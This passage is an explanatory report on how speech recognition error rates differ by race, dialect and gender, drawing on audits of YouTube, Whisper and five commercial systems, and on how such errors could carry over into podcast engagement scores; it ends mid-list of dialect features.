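# Racial and gender disparities in speech recognition accuracy, and how they could carry over into measures of media engagement

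## How speech becomes text and text becomes an engagement score

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. It produces captions for online video, transcripts for podcast apps and text from dictated messages. Researchers who compare automatic transcripts with human ones have repeatedly found that ASR makes more errors when transcribing Black Americans than white Americans. Their findings on differences between women and men are inconsistent.

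An error in a caption misleads the person reading it. Transcription errors may also affect large-scale analysis, because platforms, advertisers and researchers often use transcripts to study thousands of podcasts or videos. If the transcripts are worse for one group of speakers, scores computed from them could be worse for that group too. This report uses "carry-over" to mean a gap in transcript accuracy that produces a gap in a later score or decision. Many audits have measured the accuracy gaps, and researchers have measured carry-over in a tutoring tool. *Modeling Language Usage and Listener Engagement in Podcasts* (Reddy, Yu and colleagues, 2021), Spotify's study of which podcasts keep listeners, lists racial and gender disparities in recognition among the questions for future work. No study appears to have directly measured whether those disparities affect engagement scores.

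### From sound to words

A recogniser first cuts the recording into short overlapping windows. In Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, each window covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). For each window, the software computes the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands. This produces a table of numbers with a hundred rows for every second of speech. An average word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or 25 rows. The recogniser therefore has to map a long sequence of rows to a much shorter sequence of words, and nothing in the recording marks where one word stops and the next begins.

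Older systems divided this job among parts that engineers trained separately, an arrangement that Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, call the classical architecture. An acoustic model estimated how well the sound matched each possible sequence of speech units, such as the three sounds in "pen". A pronunciation dictionary linked those units to words. A language model, which had no access to the audio, estimated how probable a sequence of words was in the first place. After "the dog jumped over the", for instance, a language model might give "fence" a probability of 5%, in an example from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. The system then searched for the word sequence W that, given the sound X, had the highest value of

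P(X | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model and the dictionary supply the first factor, and the language model supplies the second. If the sound fits "pin" and "pen" about equally well, the second factor leads the recognizer to choose "pen" in "sign it with a pen." It can also lead the recognizer to choose the wrong word when a speaker says something that was rare in the language model's training text.

Newer systems are mostly "end to end". Engineers train one neural network on recordings and their transcripts, and the training adjusts all of its parts together. In a common design, an encoder condenses the table of numbers, and a decoder then outputs the text piece by piece. Each piece depends on the encoded audio and on the text so far:

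P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Because every factor after the first includes the preceding text, the decoder learns a language model implicitly, as Jurafsky and Martin note. In an end-to-end system, researchers cannot take this language model out and test it separately, so they have a harder time telling whether an error came from the sound or the wording than they would with a classical system.

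The newer systems also differ a good deal among themselves. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, count three generations now in use:

- networks that map audio straight to characters, with no language model at all
- encoder-decoder systems like Whisper, with an implicit one
- systems that feed the encoded audio into a large language model (LLM) that has already learned from huge amounts of text

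In *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of recognisers, systems with a transformer decoder, in some cases an LLM, had the lowest average error rates. Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues (2026), in *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model*, also credit LLMs with the recent gains in accuracy, although one of their own small models came within 0.7% of the leader without an LLM. LLMs learn mostly from standard written English, so a recogniser that uses one could alter other kinds of English to fit that standard. Because design can affect disparities, an audit of a 2019 system can't establish how well a 2026 system transcribes the same speaker.

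### Counting the errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Someone first makes or corrects a transcript by hand, and this human transcript serves as the standard. A program then lines up the automatic transcript with it, using as few edits as possible, and counts three kinds of error. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the human transcript,

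WER = (S + D + I) / N

Take a speaker who says the ten words "my brother called last night to tell us the news", and a recogniser that gets three things wrong:

| Human transcript | Automatic transcript | Error |
|---|---|---|
| my | my | |
| brother | mother | substitution |
| called | called | |
| last | last | |
| night | night | |
| to | (nothing) | deletion |
| tell | tell | |
| us | us | |
| (nothing) | all | insertion |
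| the | the | |
| news | news | |

The WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. The system transcribed eight of the ten spoken words correctly, which is 80% rather than 70%, because the third error is an extra word that nobody said.

Insertions are also why WER can exceed 100%. The denominator counts only the words in the human transcript, but the recogniser can add any number of words. Ginjala and colleagues report a case from Indian-accented speech. The speaker read the ten words "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", and a large version of Whisper output "the 1st day of" repeatedly. Three repetitions of that phrase make twelve wrong words, which count as ten substitutions and two insertions. The WER is then 120%, and each further repetition adds 40 percentage points.

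The number of errors depends heavily on the kind of speech. In the figures that Jurafsky and Martin collected from around 2023 and 2024, good systems had a word error rate (WER) of 1.4% on clean audiobook recordings, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers and 25.5% on dinner parties with distant microphones. Because the recordings and rooms differ, the 16.2% does not by itself measure a racial gap. The audiobook figure is a poor guide to accuracy on conversation, which is what many podcasts consist of. The newer model from Kingsbury and colleagues shows the same pattern, with a WER of 1.3% on the clean audiobooks and 8.3% on recorded meetings.

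WER is a crude measure even when the recordings are comparable, because it gives every word the same weight. In the example above, substituting "mother" for "brother" changes who made the call, while inserting "all" changes almost nothing, yet each counts as one error. According to Jurafsky and Martin, researchers generally agree that a measure that gives more weight to important words would be better, but they have not found one that suits every use.

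A recogniser's WER also doesn't show which kinds of error it makes. On the same Indian-accented recordings, Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 17.6% for a small version of Whisper and 19.0% for the large one, but insertions made up 18% of the small version's errors and 51% of the large version's. Someone searching the transcripts for a name would be affected mostly by substitutions and deletions, while insertions would mislead someone counting how many words a host speaks per minute.

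Before they compute WER, researchers often "normalise" both transcripts, for example by spelling out contractions or removing "uh" and "um". This is sensible if the aim is to judge whether the content came through. But a recogniser can then drop every "um" without raising its WER, and an analyst who later uses its transcripts to study hesitant speech will undercount the hesitations.

### African American English, race and accent

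African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and its rules are as regular as those of any other variety. One speaker in the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used said "he a pastor". In mainstream US English, the variety that broadcasters and schools treat as standard, this would be "he's a pastor". The omission follows a rule. AAE speakers can leave out "is" roughly where mainstream English can shorten it to "'s", but they keep it where mainstream English can't shorten it, as at the end of "that's what he is".

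The pronunciation of AAE is just as patterned. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists features such as simplifying consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes", and using an "f" sound in "with", which gives "wif". Many speakers also use the same vowel in "pin" and "pen". Each of these features can lead a recogniser to the wrong word if it was trained mainly on people who speak differently. In the paper's examples, recognisers transcribed "test" as "tess" and "pen" as "pin".

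Race, dialect and accent overlap but are different things, so AAE is not simply the speech of Black people. Race is a social category, and in datasets it is usually self-reported. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. An accent involves only pronunciation, so a person can combine mainstream grammar with an Indian or a Southern accent. A Black newsreader may use no AAE features on air, and many white Southerners pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. Even the interviewees whom Koenecke and colleagues chose from a collection of African American speech used AAE "to varying degrees".

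Many audits compare racial groups even though the likely cause of the errors is the way people speak. The reason is largely practical, since datasets often come with labels for race, whereas measuring dialect takes expert labour. Koenecke and colleagues measured dialect density, the number of AAE features in a stretch of speech divided by its number of words, so that one feature in every ten words gives 0.1. People had to count the features by hand, and the team did this for 150 of its 2,141 clips of Black speakers. A better reason to compare racial groups is that race is the right label for studying who the errors harm, whatever their cause. For repairing the software, though, race is only a stand-in for something in the sound or the wording.

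Labelling speakers by ethnicity or by accent can change how evenly a recogniser appears to perform across groups. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on two collections of read speech, one labelled by ethnicity and one by accent. For each recogniser and collection, they divided the highest group error rate by the lowest. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a ratio of 1.8 by accent, the most even result of the nine, but 3.0 by ethnicity. Granite-Speech-2B had a ratio of 3.3 by accent and 2.5 by ethnicity. Some of this contrast may come from differences between the two sets of recordings. Everyone in the ethnicity collection also read the same prompts, so a sentence with AAE grammar, such as "he a pastor", was unlikely to occur. A racial gap in such data can therefore reflect pronunciation or recording conditions, but hardly grammar.

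### From transcript to score

Apple (2025) announced in March that its podcast service had transcribed 100 million episodes, including the whole back catalogue in the 13 languages it supports. Apple creates a transcript shortly after a new episode appears and labels it "Automatically generated", unless the podcaster supplies one. Listeners can search the transcript for a word or phrase and start playing from that point. If the recogniser gets a guest's name wrong, searching the transcript for that name will not find it. Apple advises podcasters to put the names of hosts and guests in their descriptions so that the transcript spells them correctly.

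Spotify also uses transcripts to help listeners navigate episodes. Most episodes have no chapters from their creators, and *PODTILE* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model to write them from the transcript. McNamara, a product director at Spotify, writes in *How Spotify Designs Podcast Discovery at Scale* that the company can show a listener the chapter "most likely to resonate". Choosing that chapter comes close to judging what people will find engaging, but McNamara does not explain which signals Spotify uses. YouTube captions videos automatically and warns creators in *Use automatic captioning* that accents and dialects may cause errors. None of these descriptions mentions a score for how engaging an item is.

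A speech recogniser first turns the audio into a transcript. A second program turns the transcript into text features, which are numbers such as the share of positive words, the variety of the vocabulary or the words per minute. A model then combines these features into a predicted engagement score. Researchers train the model on examples for which they already know how the audience behaved, adjusting the weight of each feature until the predictions fit those examples as well as possible. The trained model can then score an episode that nobody has heard.

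An episode transcript that Reddy and colleagues print as a sample of their data shows how a transcription error can change the word counts that a model could use to predict engagement. The automatic transcript turns the show's title, *Witch Wednesdays*, into "which Wednesdays", and a host who is apparently Tara in one sentence is Terrell a little later. The error in the title occurs twice in the opening lines alone, so a program that counts words will find "witch" at least two times too few and "which" at least two times too many. One of the team's models associated "which" with low engagement. A few miscounted words are unlikely to have changed the prediction much, and nothing suggests that this show suffered.

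Engagement metrics are easy to confuse with the engagement scores that models produce to predict them. A metric measures how an audience behaves. Reddy and colleagues used the stream rate, the share of an episode's first-time listeners who play at least five minutes of it. If 200 people try a show for the first time and 140 of them are still listening after five minutes, the stream rate is 70%. A score is a prediction from the content, here from the words, so a model can rate an episode a likely success before anyone has played it.

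Transcript errors can change the score, because the model works from the transcript. They don't directly change the stream rate, which remains 70% however badly the software transcribes an episode, because the same 140 people stayed. But if a platform uses transcripts to decide which episodes or chapters to show to whom, an error could affect the stream rate indirectly by changing who listens.

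## YouTube's automatic captions, and whether women or men are transcribed worse

Popular accounts often state that speech recognition works less well for women. Bajorek (2019) made this claim in the Harvard Business Review article *Voice Recognition Still Has Significant Race and Gender Biases*, and also claimed that it works less well for people who aren't white. In an often repeated finding, the linguist Rachael Tatman checked YouTube's automatic captions by hand and found more errors in women's words than in men's. Tests on other kinds of speech have since given mixed results, and researchers who later studied YouTube captions found more errors in men's words.

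### Word lists in accent videos

Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, used "accent tag" home videos, in which people introduce themselves, describe where their way of speaking comes from, and read aloud a list of words that are pronounced differently in different places. She chose 80 speakers, eight women and eight men each from California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. She compared YouTube's captions for the word list with what each person had said to calculate each speaker's WER.

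The WER was higher for women than for men, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Tatman's statistical model allowed for differences between individual speakers and for the year, because YouTube's recogniser was improving over the five years the videos came from. The gender gap was widest among speakers from New Zealand and New England. Women did not have reliably fewer errors than men in any of the five regions.

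Captions for Scottish speakers had more errors than those for speakers from the United States or New Zealand. New Zealand's speakers had the second-lowest error rate of the five groups, though the country has fewer people than Scotland and about the same income per head. This counts against one explanation Tatman considered, that Scotland was too small or too poor to be well represented in Google's data. The study can't show a racial gap, because the speakers didn't state their race and Tatman chose not to guess.

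A word list is an unusually hard test for a recogniser. When someone reads out "route", "aunt" and "pecan" one after another, the language model has no sentence to use as context, so the software has to rely almost entirely on the sound. The pronunciation of the words on this list also varies by region. "Lawyer" usually starts like "loy" in New England and California but like "law" in Georgia. The test is therefore good at exposing differences between accents, but its error rates are a poor estimate of how well YouTube would have captioned the same people in conversation.

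### The 70% figure and Google's reply

Tatman had released a first analysis in 2016, and its numbers were repeated more widely than those in the paper. Larson reported in *Research shows gender bias in Google's voice recognition* that Tatman had checked more than 1,500 words in 50 videos and found a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. According to the Eticas Foundation, YouTube captioned 60% of the average man's words correctly and 47% of the average woman's.

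Tatman also expressed the gap as a Cohen's d of 0.7, which means that the averages for men and women were 0.7 standard deviations apart. If accuracy follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the chance that a randomly chosen man has better captions than a randomly chosen woman is

Φ(0.7 / √2) ≈ 0.69

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With no gap the chance would be 50%. Tatman described the result, correctly, as "an almost 70% chance". The blog post *You've gone ultrasonic again* (2019) relays a different version from Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women*, in which Google's software was "70% more likely to accurately recognise male speech". That is a much larger effect. With the averages of 60% and 47%, YouTube was about 28% more likely to caption a man's word correctly than a woman's (60 / 47 ≈ 1.28).

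Google disputed the finding. A representative told Larson that the sample was relatively small and that the article didn't explain how Tatman had drawn it. The company also cited its own 2015 paper on building a recogniser for children, in which its software had a WER 10% lower for female speakers than for male ones. The two results came from different tests on different recordings, so they could both be right. But Google's figure makes it hard to believe that its technology was worse at women's voices in general.

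Tatman's next study, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), supported that doubt. It tested YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech on four dialects of American English and found no reliable difference between women and men in either system. YouTube's error rates did differ by race and by dialect, and were lowest on average for white speakers and for speakers of "General American", an accent without strong regional features. Bing's error rates also varied by race and dialect, but not by enough to rule out chance.

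Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) point out in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* that the second study was larger and that its speakers read connected text instead of single words. They add that the General American speakers were all voice professionals. Their practice in speaking clearly may explain the dialect result, but Garnerin and colleagues know of no such explanation for the racial one. Together, the two 2017 studies suggest that the gender gap appeared when the recogniser transcribed isolated words and disappeared when it transcribed sentences. The studies also used different speakers, though, so the type of speech may not be the whole reason.

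By the early 2020s the gap on YouTube had reversed, with more errors for men than for women. Dubois, Holliday and colleagues (2024), in *Fair or Fare?*, collected 846 TED talks, each by a different speaker, and compared automatic transcripts from seven platforms with TED's own human transcripts. They uploaded the talks to YouTube, Facebook and Microsoft Stream, and played them into meetings on Zoom, Google Meet, Webex and BlueJeans. The average WER was 7.6% for men and 5.9% for women. Men had more errors on every platform, and the difference remained after the team controlled for race, first language and speed of speech. On YouTube the gap was 2.1 percentage points. The team shared the results with the companies, and YouTube and Microsoft replied that the findings matched their internal testing.

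TED talks are rehearsed, so caption accuracy on them is a limited guide to accuracy on podcasts. The team also had to infer each speaker's gender and race, mostly from Wikipedia pages and from watching the talks. Unlike Tatman and Kasten, they found no statistically significant racial difference in accuracy on these recordings, but they warn against taking this as evidence that there is none. Prominent people giving a prepared speech are likely to avoid the dialect features that cause errors elsewhere. The experiments began in 2022, and YouTube may have replaced its recogniser since.

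### Telephone calls, broadcasts and podcasts

In *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?*, Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005) tested recognisers on about 20 hours of American English and French, including prepared broadcasts and spontaneous telephone speech. Women had a lower WER than men in every condition, by between 0.7% and 7%.

Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (*Which words are hard to recognize?*, 2010) also found higher error rates for men than for women, in 72 American telephone conversations with 144 speakers. They examined two of the best research systems of 2004. The one from a group led by the institute SRI had an error rate of 19.8% for men and 16.7% for women, and Cambridge University's had 18.1% and 15.3%. Two decades later, good systems made about a third as many errors on telephone calls between strangers.

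Limited early evidence suggested the opposite pattern. Diagnostic Imaging's *Gender affects speech recognition accuracy rates* describes a University of Maryland test in which trainee radiologists dictated to a commercial recogniser. The women had a significantly higher error rate, but the test involved only five women and five men.

Garnerin and colleagues found a much larger gap against women in French broadcasting. They trained a classical speech recogniser on about 100 hours of radio and television, in which women made up 33% of the speakers but had only 23% of the speaking time. On 70 hours of other programmes, the recogniser's average WER was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

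The gap between women and men depended on the speaker's role and on whether the speech was prepared. Garnerin and colleagues classed speakers as "anchors", roughly the hosts, if they had more than 1% of a programme's turns and more than 1% of its speaking time. Female and male anchors had the same median WER, 21%. Among people who fell below both thresholds, roughly the guests, the average was 49.0% for women and 38.6% for men. On prepared speech, mostly news, the team found no significant difference, and the median was slightly lower for women. On spontaneous speech, such as debates and entertainment shows, the average was 61.3% for women and 46.5% for men. A female talk-show guest was therefore likely to get a considerably worse transcript than a male one, and podcast interviews are more like talk shows than news.

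The pattern also changes with the language. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, tested OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on 19 languages. They used two collections of read sentences, Common Voice and Fleurs, and for 11 of the languages also VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches in the European Parliament. They measured the gap as a percentage of men's error rate:

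gap = 100 × (WER for women − WER for men) / WER for men

Both recognisers made fewer errors for women on average on Fleurs and in the parliamentary speeches, but which gender had more errors varied by language. Common Voice had the widest gaps in both directions. The gaps were smaller in the parliamentary speeches, even though people vary more in how they talk when they aren't reading.

A relative gap can look more serious than it is. Attanasio and colleagues note that a relative gap of 10% amounts to 0.2 percentage points if the recogniser's WER for men is 2%, and to 2 points if it is 20%. When they counted transcripts with a WER above 20% as unusable, Whisper failed on half of the men's recordings in Arabic and 40% of the women's. In Dutch it failed equally often for both. For someone who analyses transcripts in bulk, the share of unusable ones may matter more than the average error rate.

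Attanasio and colleagues could analyse speakers who identified as neither women nor men in only five Common Voice languages, with between 8 and 86 recordings in each. These speakers had more errors than men in seven of the ten combinations of language and recogniser, by as much as 53% for SeamlessM4T in Catalan. The team treats this analysis as exploratory because the samples are so small.

Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, worked with podcasts, so their recordings are the closest to the material that an engagement score would use. They took about 13 hours from a collection that Spotify had made available to researchers and had people familiar with the dialects correct the transcripts. The podcasts covered four varieties: mainstream US English, AAE, Chicano English, which developed in Mexican American communities,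 and Spanglish, which mixes English and Spanish. The team tested eight models. Two of them, a medium-sized version of Whisper and Meta's HuBERT, had these error rates:

| Variety | Whisper, men | Whisper, women | HuBERT, men | HuBERT, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 35.3% | 16.6% | 57.5% | 31.8% |
| Chicano English | 44.7% | 27.5% | 46.6% | 15.9% |
| Spanglish | 58.0% | 26.0% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
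| Mainstream US English | 17.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 32.3% |

The models made more errors on men's speech than on women's in the three minority varieties, often about twice as many. In mainstream US English, all eight models made more errors on women's speech. Across all the podcasts, Whisper's error rate was 32.8% for men and 21.5% for women, so a study that didn't separate the dialects would have missed this reversal.

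These numbers come from small groups, with nine or ten speakers of each minority variety, women and men together, so a few bad transcripts can change an average a lot. In one podcast a small version of Whisper output "Yeah, yeah" more than 30 times in a row, and for men speaking Spanglish its WER reached 171%. Harris and colleagues also found that the women switched between ways of speaking more often. Their annotators noted some switching in 87% of the recordings of women who spoke AAE and in none of the recordings of men. If the women were switching into mainstream English, part of their advantage may come from using less dialect.

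Two checks suggest that the difference among AAE speakers is nonetheless real. Women whose recordings contained no switching still had much lower error rates than the men. In 800 clips from a separate collection of interviews with African Americans, the medium Whisper model had a WER of 20.3% for men and 15.2% for women. The commercial systems that Koenecke and colleagues audited also made more errors for Black men than for Black women. The result for mainstream English is less certain, because Harris and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men when they ran the models on English speeches from the European Parliament.

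### Speaking style and disfluency

The best-supported explanation for men's higher error rates is that men and women, on average, talk differently. Adda-Decker and Lamel analysed 4,000 hours of speech and found that women kept more consistently to standard pronunciations, while men produced more repetitions and more filled pauses such as "um". Goldwater and colleagues investigated whether these habits cause the errors.

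WER describes a whole transcript, so they first needed an error score for each word. If the recogniser deleted or replaced a spoken word, the error belonged to that word. An inserted word falls between two spoken ones, and the team had no way to tell which was responsible, so they charged both with part of it:

word's error = deletion + substitution + α × insertions next to it

They set α so that the total penalty for insertions equaled that in the ordinary WER. Then they fitted a statistical model that used many factors at once to predict whether a word would have an error, including the speaker's sex, nearby disfluencies, the word's length in seconds, its pitch and loudness, and its probability under the language model.

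Disfluency was strongly associated with errors. In the SRI system, words just before a broken-off word such as "wh-" had an error rate of 32.2%, against 18.2% for words overall. After the statistical model accounted for disfluency and the other factors, the speaker's sex no longer made a significant difference in the Cambridge system. In the SRI system, the odds of an error were still 1.2 times as high for men, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). Most of the gap in these calls was therefore associated with men's false starts, repetitions and shorter words. Individual speakers still differed enormously after these adjustments, so gender is a weak guide to how well a recogniser will transcribe a particular person.

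Style could explain other results as well. Dubois and colleagues suggest that women giving TED talks may speak more formally than men, particularly where they expect the audience to stereotype them. *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* notes that linguists have long known that women and men use dialect features differently, so an apparent gender gap may come partly from dialect. This fits the results for podcasts in AAE, but not obviously those for podcasts in mainstream English, where women had more errors.

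### Pitch

The first explanation people think of is probably that women's voices are higher. Biometric Update's *Gender equality in speech recognition inherently challenging* reports a version of it from Delip Rao, a co-founder of a speech technology company. He argued that physical differences between voices make it difficult to serve both sexes equally well, and that the standard way of turning sound into numbers often makes the problem worse.

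Tatman tested the idea on a small scale. She recorded one woman reading the 62 words of the accent list at an average pitch of 192 hertz, then used audio software to make three higher and three lower versions in steps of 20 hertz. The lowest, at about 132 hertz, was not far from a typical man's pitch. She uploaded all seven recordings to YouTube, and the captions had 9 errors in 434 words, or about 2%. (The paper misprints the rate as .002 instead of .02.) Pitch made no significant difference to the error rate.

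However, the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of pitch, because the woman spoke slowly and clearly in a standard American accent and YouTube captioned nearly everything correctly at every pitch. Speakers also differ in the size and shape of their vocal tracts, which affect the frequencies a voice emphasises. A recogniser may be sensitive to those differences even if pitch alone has no effect.

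Larger studies also found that pitch plays a minor role at most. Goldwater and colleagues compared each word's pitch with the average for the speaker's sex. Errors hardly changed across the usual range and rose only for unusually high words. Dubois and colleagues found slightly more errors for higher voices after controlling for gender. That would put women at a disadvantage, yet men had more errors in their data. Attanasio and colleagues found no consistent link between the gender gaps and pitch, loudness or speaking rate across their 19 languages. Pitch correlated strongly with the gap only when SeamlessM4T transcribed the parliamentary speeches. The kinds of words that women and men used didn't explain the gaps either.

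### Training data and the speaker's role

Tatman attributed the gap to developers training recognisers on too little speech from some groups. She reasoned that software should learn to understand unfamiliar accents as people do, by hearing them. Earlier systems had done better for women, so women's speech couldn't be inherently harder to recognise. She also pointed to imbalances in widely used collections of recordings, such as TIMIT, in which about 69% of the speech comes from men. But Google didn't disclose what it had trained YouTube's recogniser on, so she couldn't check her explanation.

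The French broadcasts are the strongest evidence for her view, because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. Women had under a quarter of the speaking time in those data, yet the system transcribed female anchors as accurately as male ones. Garnerin and colleagues propose that a later step made up for the shortage. The system adjusted its acoustic model to each speaker, and it could do this better for a host who talked often than for a guest who spoke twice. If they are right, the unadjusted model fitted women's voices less well, and only women who talked a lot provided enough speech to correct this. They suggest testing the idea by repeating the experiment without the adjustment. Anchors are also practised speakers, so their clear delivery may have helped as much as the amount they spoke.

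Experiments that change the training data have given the theory less support. Harris and colleagues describe two of them. In a 2022 study of French, Boito and others trained models on different proportions of female and male speech and found no significant gap in performance between the gender-specific and the balanced models. In a 2023 study, Gody and Harwath found that the balance of women and men in the data used to adapt a model made little difference, while more speakers and a wider range of topics improved accuracy. Whisper and SeamlessM4T also did not do worse for women on most of the recordings that Attanasio and colleagues tried, which suggests that a shortage of women's speech is not enough to produce a gap, assuming that the models' training data were as male as most speech collections are.

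Attanasio and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess whether a speaker was a woman or a man from the numbers that Whisper's encoder produces from the audio. In languages where the classifier guessed more accurately, Whisper's error rates tended to be less unfavourable to women relative to men, and sometimes favoured women. The correlation was −0.65 across the 19 languages in Common Voice. Whisper evidently represents women's and men's speech differently, but a correlation across 19 languages, without an experiment, can't establish that this difference causes the gap in errors.

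Attanasio and colleagues couldn't compare the gaps with the amount of women's speech in each language's training data, because neither OpenAI nor Meta had released that information. Without a cause that holds across recordings, an analyst can't correct podcast transcripts with a general rule about women's or men's voices. They would need human transcripts of a sample of the same podcasts, with enough women and men in each dialect to compare them.

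## Five commercial systems tested on Black and white Americans

The best-known evidence of a racial gap comes from a 2019 test in which Koenecke and colleagues had speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribe interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average WER across the five systems was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The team concluded that the gap came from how the recognisers processed the sound of Black speakers' speech rather than its wording, though other experiments suggest that grammar also matters.

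### Matching the recordings

The recordings came from two collections of interviews that linguists had made to study how people talk. The Black speakers were in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). They lived in Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina; Rochester, New York, a mid-sized city; and Washington, DC. The white speakers were in Voices of California and came from Sacramento and from Humboldt County, a rural and mostly white area. Both collections included transcripts written by people.

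The team extracted stretches of the interviews in which only the interviewee spoke. Each snippet began and ended at a natural pause and lasted between 5 and 50 seconds, since some of the systems couldn't transcribe longer files. After dropping interviews with poor audio and snippets of fewer than five words, the team had 4,445 snippets of Black speakers and 4,372 of white speakers.

A comparison of all these snippets could have been misleading, because age and gender also affect error rates. If one collection had more old men in it, a difference in age or gender could pass for a difference in race. The team therefore used a technique called propensity-score matching. It fitted a statistical model that estimated, for each snippet,

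score = P(speaker is Black | age, gender, length of snippet)

The team then paired each snippet with one from the other group that had almost the same score, used no snippet twice, and discarded those without a close partner. If the California interviews included more retired people, for example, a 70-year-old's snippet would get a low score and be paired with a similarly low-scoring snippet, probably from another older person. Two snippets in a pair could still differ in age or gender, but the two groups were closely matched overall on all three characteristics.

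The matching left 2,141 snippets from each group, or 19.8 hours of audio. The average snippet lasted 17 seconds, the average speaker was 45, and 44% of the snippets were of men. The matching could not remove differences in factors the model left out, such as where people lived, what they talked about and what equipment the interviewers used.

Before scoring, the team normalised the human and automatic transcripts, for example by changing "aks" to "ask" and "gonna" to "going to". It also removed swear words and fillers such as "um" because the five systems handled them differently. The published error rates therefore don't cover swear words or fillers.

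The transcribers marked some speech as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of the Californian ones. The team deleted these marks and scored the remaining words. When it excluded snippets with questionable content, the results were nearly identical.

### Error rates by company, race and gender

Every system's word error rate (WER) was nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate overall, with a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. It may have done worse because it produced text while the audio was still coming in, whereas the others seem to have processed the whole snippet first.

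Microsoft's system, the most accurate of the five, made more errors on Black speakers than Apple's, the least accurate, made on white speakers. A Black customer therefore couldn't have gotten the accuracy white customers got by choosing a better product.

Stanford University's press release for the study, *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret* (2020), reported that the systems "misunderstood 35 percent of the words spoken by blacks". That is slightly too strong, because the 35 percent is a word error rate, which also counts words the systems inserted that the speaker never said.

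The gap differed between men and women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black speakers | 41% | 30% |
| White speakers | 21% | 17% |

The systems had higher error rates for men than for women in both groups, by 11 percentage points among Black speakers and 4 among white speakers. Other researchers have also found more errors for men in most of the English conversation they have tested. Race made more difference than gender, and the error rate was higher for Black women than for white men. The team had matched Black speakers with white speakers but not women with men, so it checked the gender result with a regression that accounted for age and snippet length. The gender gap was again much larger among Black speakers.

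The paper reports standard errors of at most 0.6 percentage points for these averages. They appear to be calculated as if every snippet were a separate observation, but the 42 white speakers supplied about 51 snippets each, and one person's snippets probably resemble each other. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, though hardly large enough to explain a gap of 16 points.

### Transcripts that are mostly wrong

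The 16-point gap in average WER doesn't show how the errors are spread. Every Black speaker's transcript could be somewhat worse, with most still readable, or many could be fine and many useless. To find out, Koenecke and colleagues averaged the five systems' error rates for each snippet and counted the snippets with a WER above 50%. These made up 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black speakers' snippets were therefore about 14 times as likely to exceed 50%, although their average WER was a little under twice that of white speakers' snippets.

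The second comparison matters more to researchers who discard bad transcripts. Dropping every snippet with an error rate above 50% from the matched sample would remove about 490 of the Black speakers' snippets and only about 34 of the white speakers'. Black speakers' share of the sample would fall from half to 44%. Those who remained would mostly be the ones whose speech the recogniser already handles well, so they would no longer represent Black speakers as a group.

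Keeping every transcript creates a different problem for someone who uses them individually, for instance to decide what a particular recording is about. Nearly one in four of the Black speakers' transcripts would be mostly wrong, compared with about one in 60 of the white speakers'. Errors in a few transcripts may matter little to a total over thousands of recordings, but accurate transcripts of other recordings don't help the person whose own was transcribed badly.

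The 23% and 1.6% figures can't predict how many whole podcast episodes would have unusable transcripts. An episode is far longer than 17 seconds, and a host with some garbled passages may have many clear ones. The 50% line is also a rough convention, and the share of unusable transcripts would differ between companies' systems.

### Dialect density at the five sites

Error rates also varied a great deal among the Black speakers. The team calculated the median WER at each site and, for the three CORAAL sites, the average dialect density in 50 snippets:

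| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 18% | not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 15% | not measured |

The recognisers did almost as well on Black speakers in Rochester as on white speakers in Sacramento. A recogniser receives only the sound of a voice, not the speaker's race, so it should make fewer errors on Black speakers who use little AAE. The Rochester speakers fit that account, as they used about a quarter as many AAE features per word as the speakers in Princeville.

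To measure density, a linguist familiar with AAE listened to each snippet and noted every feature of the dialect in it. One speaker in Princeville said "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist found five features in this sentence:

- "at" without its final consonant
- "that" with a "d" sound at the start
- "Enterprise" with a vowel-like sound in place of the "r" before the "p"
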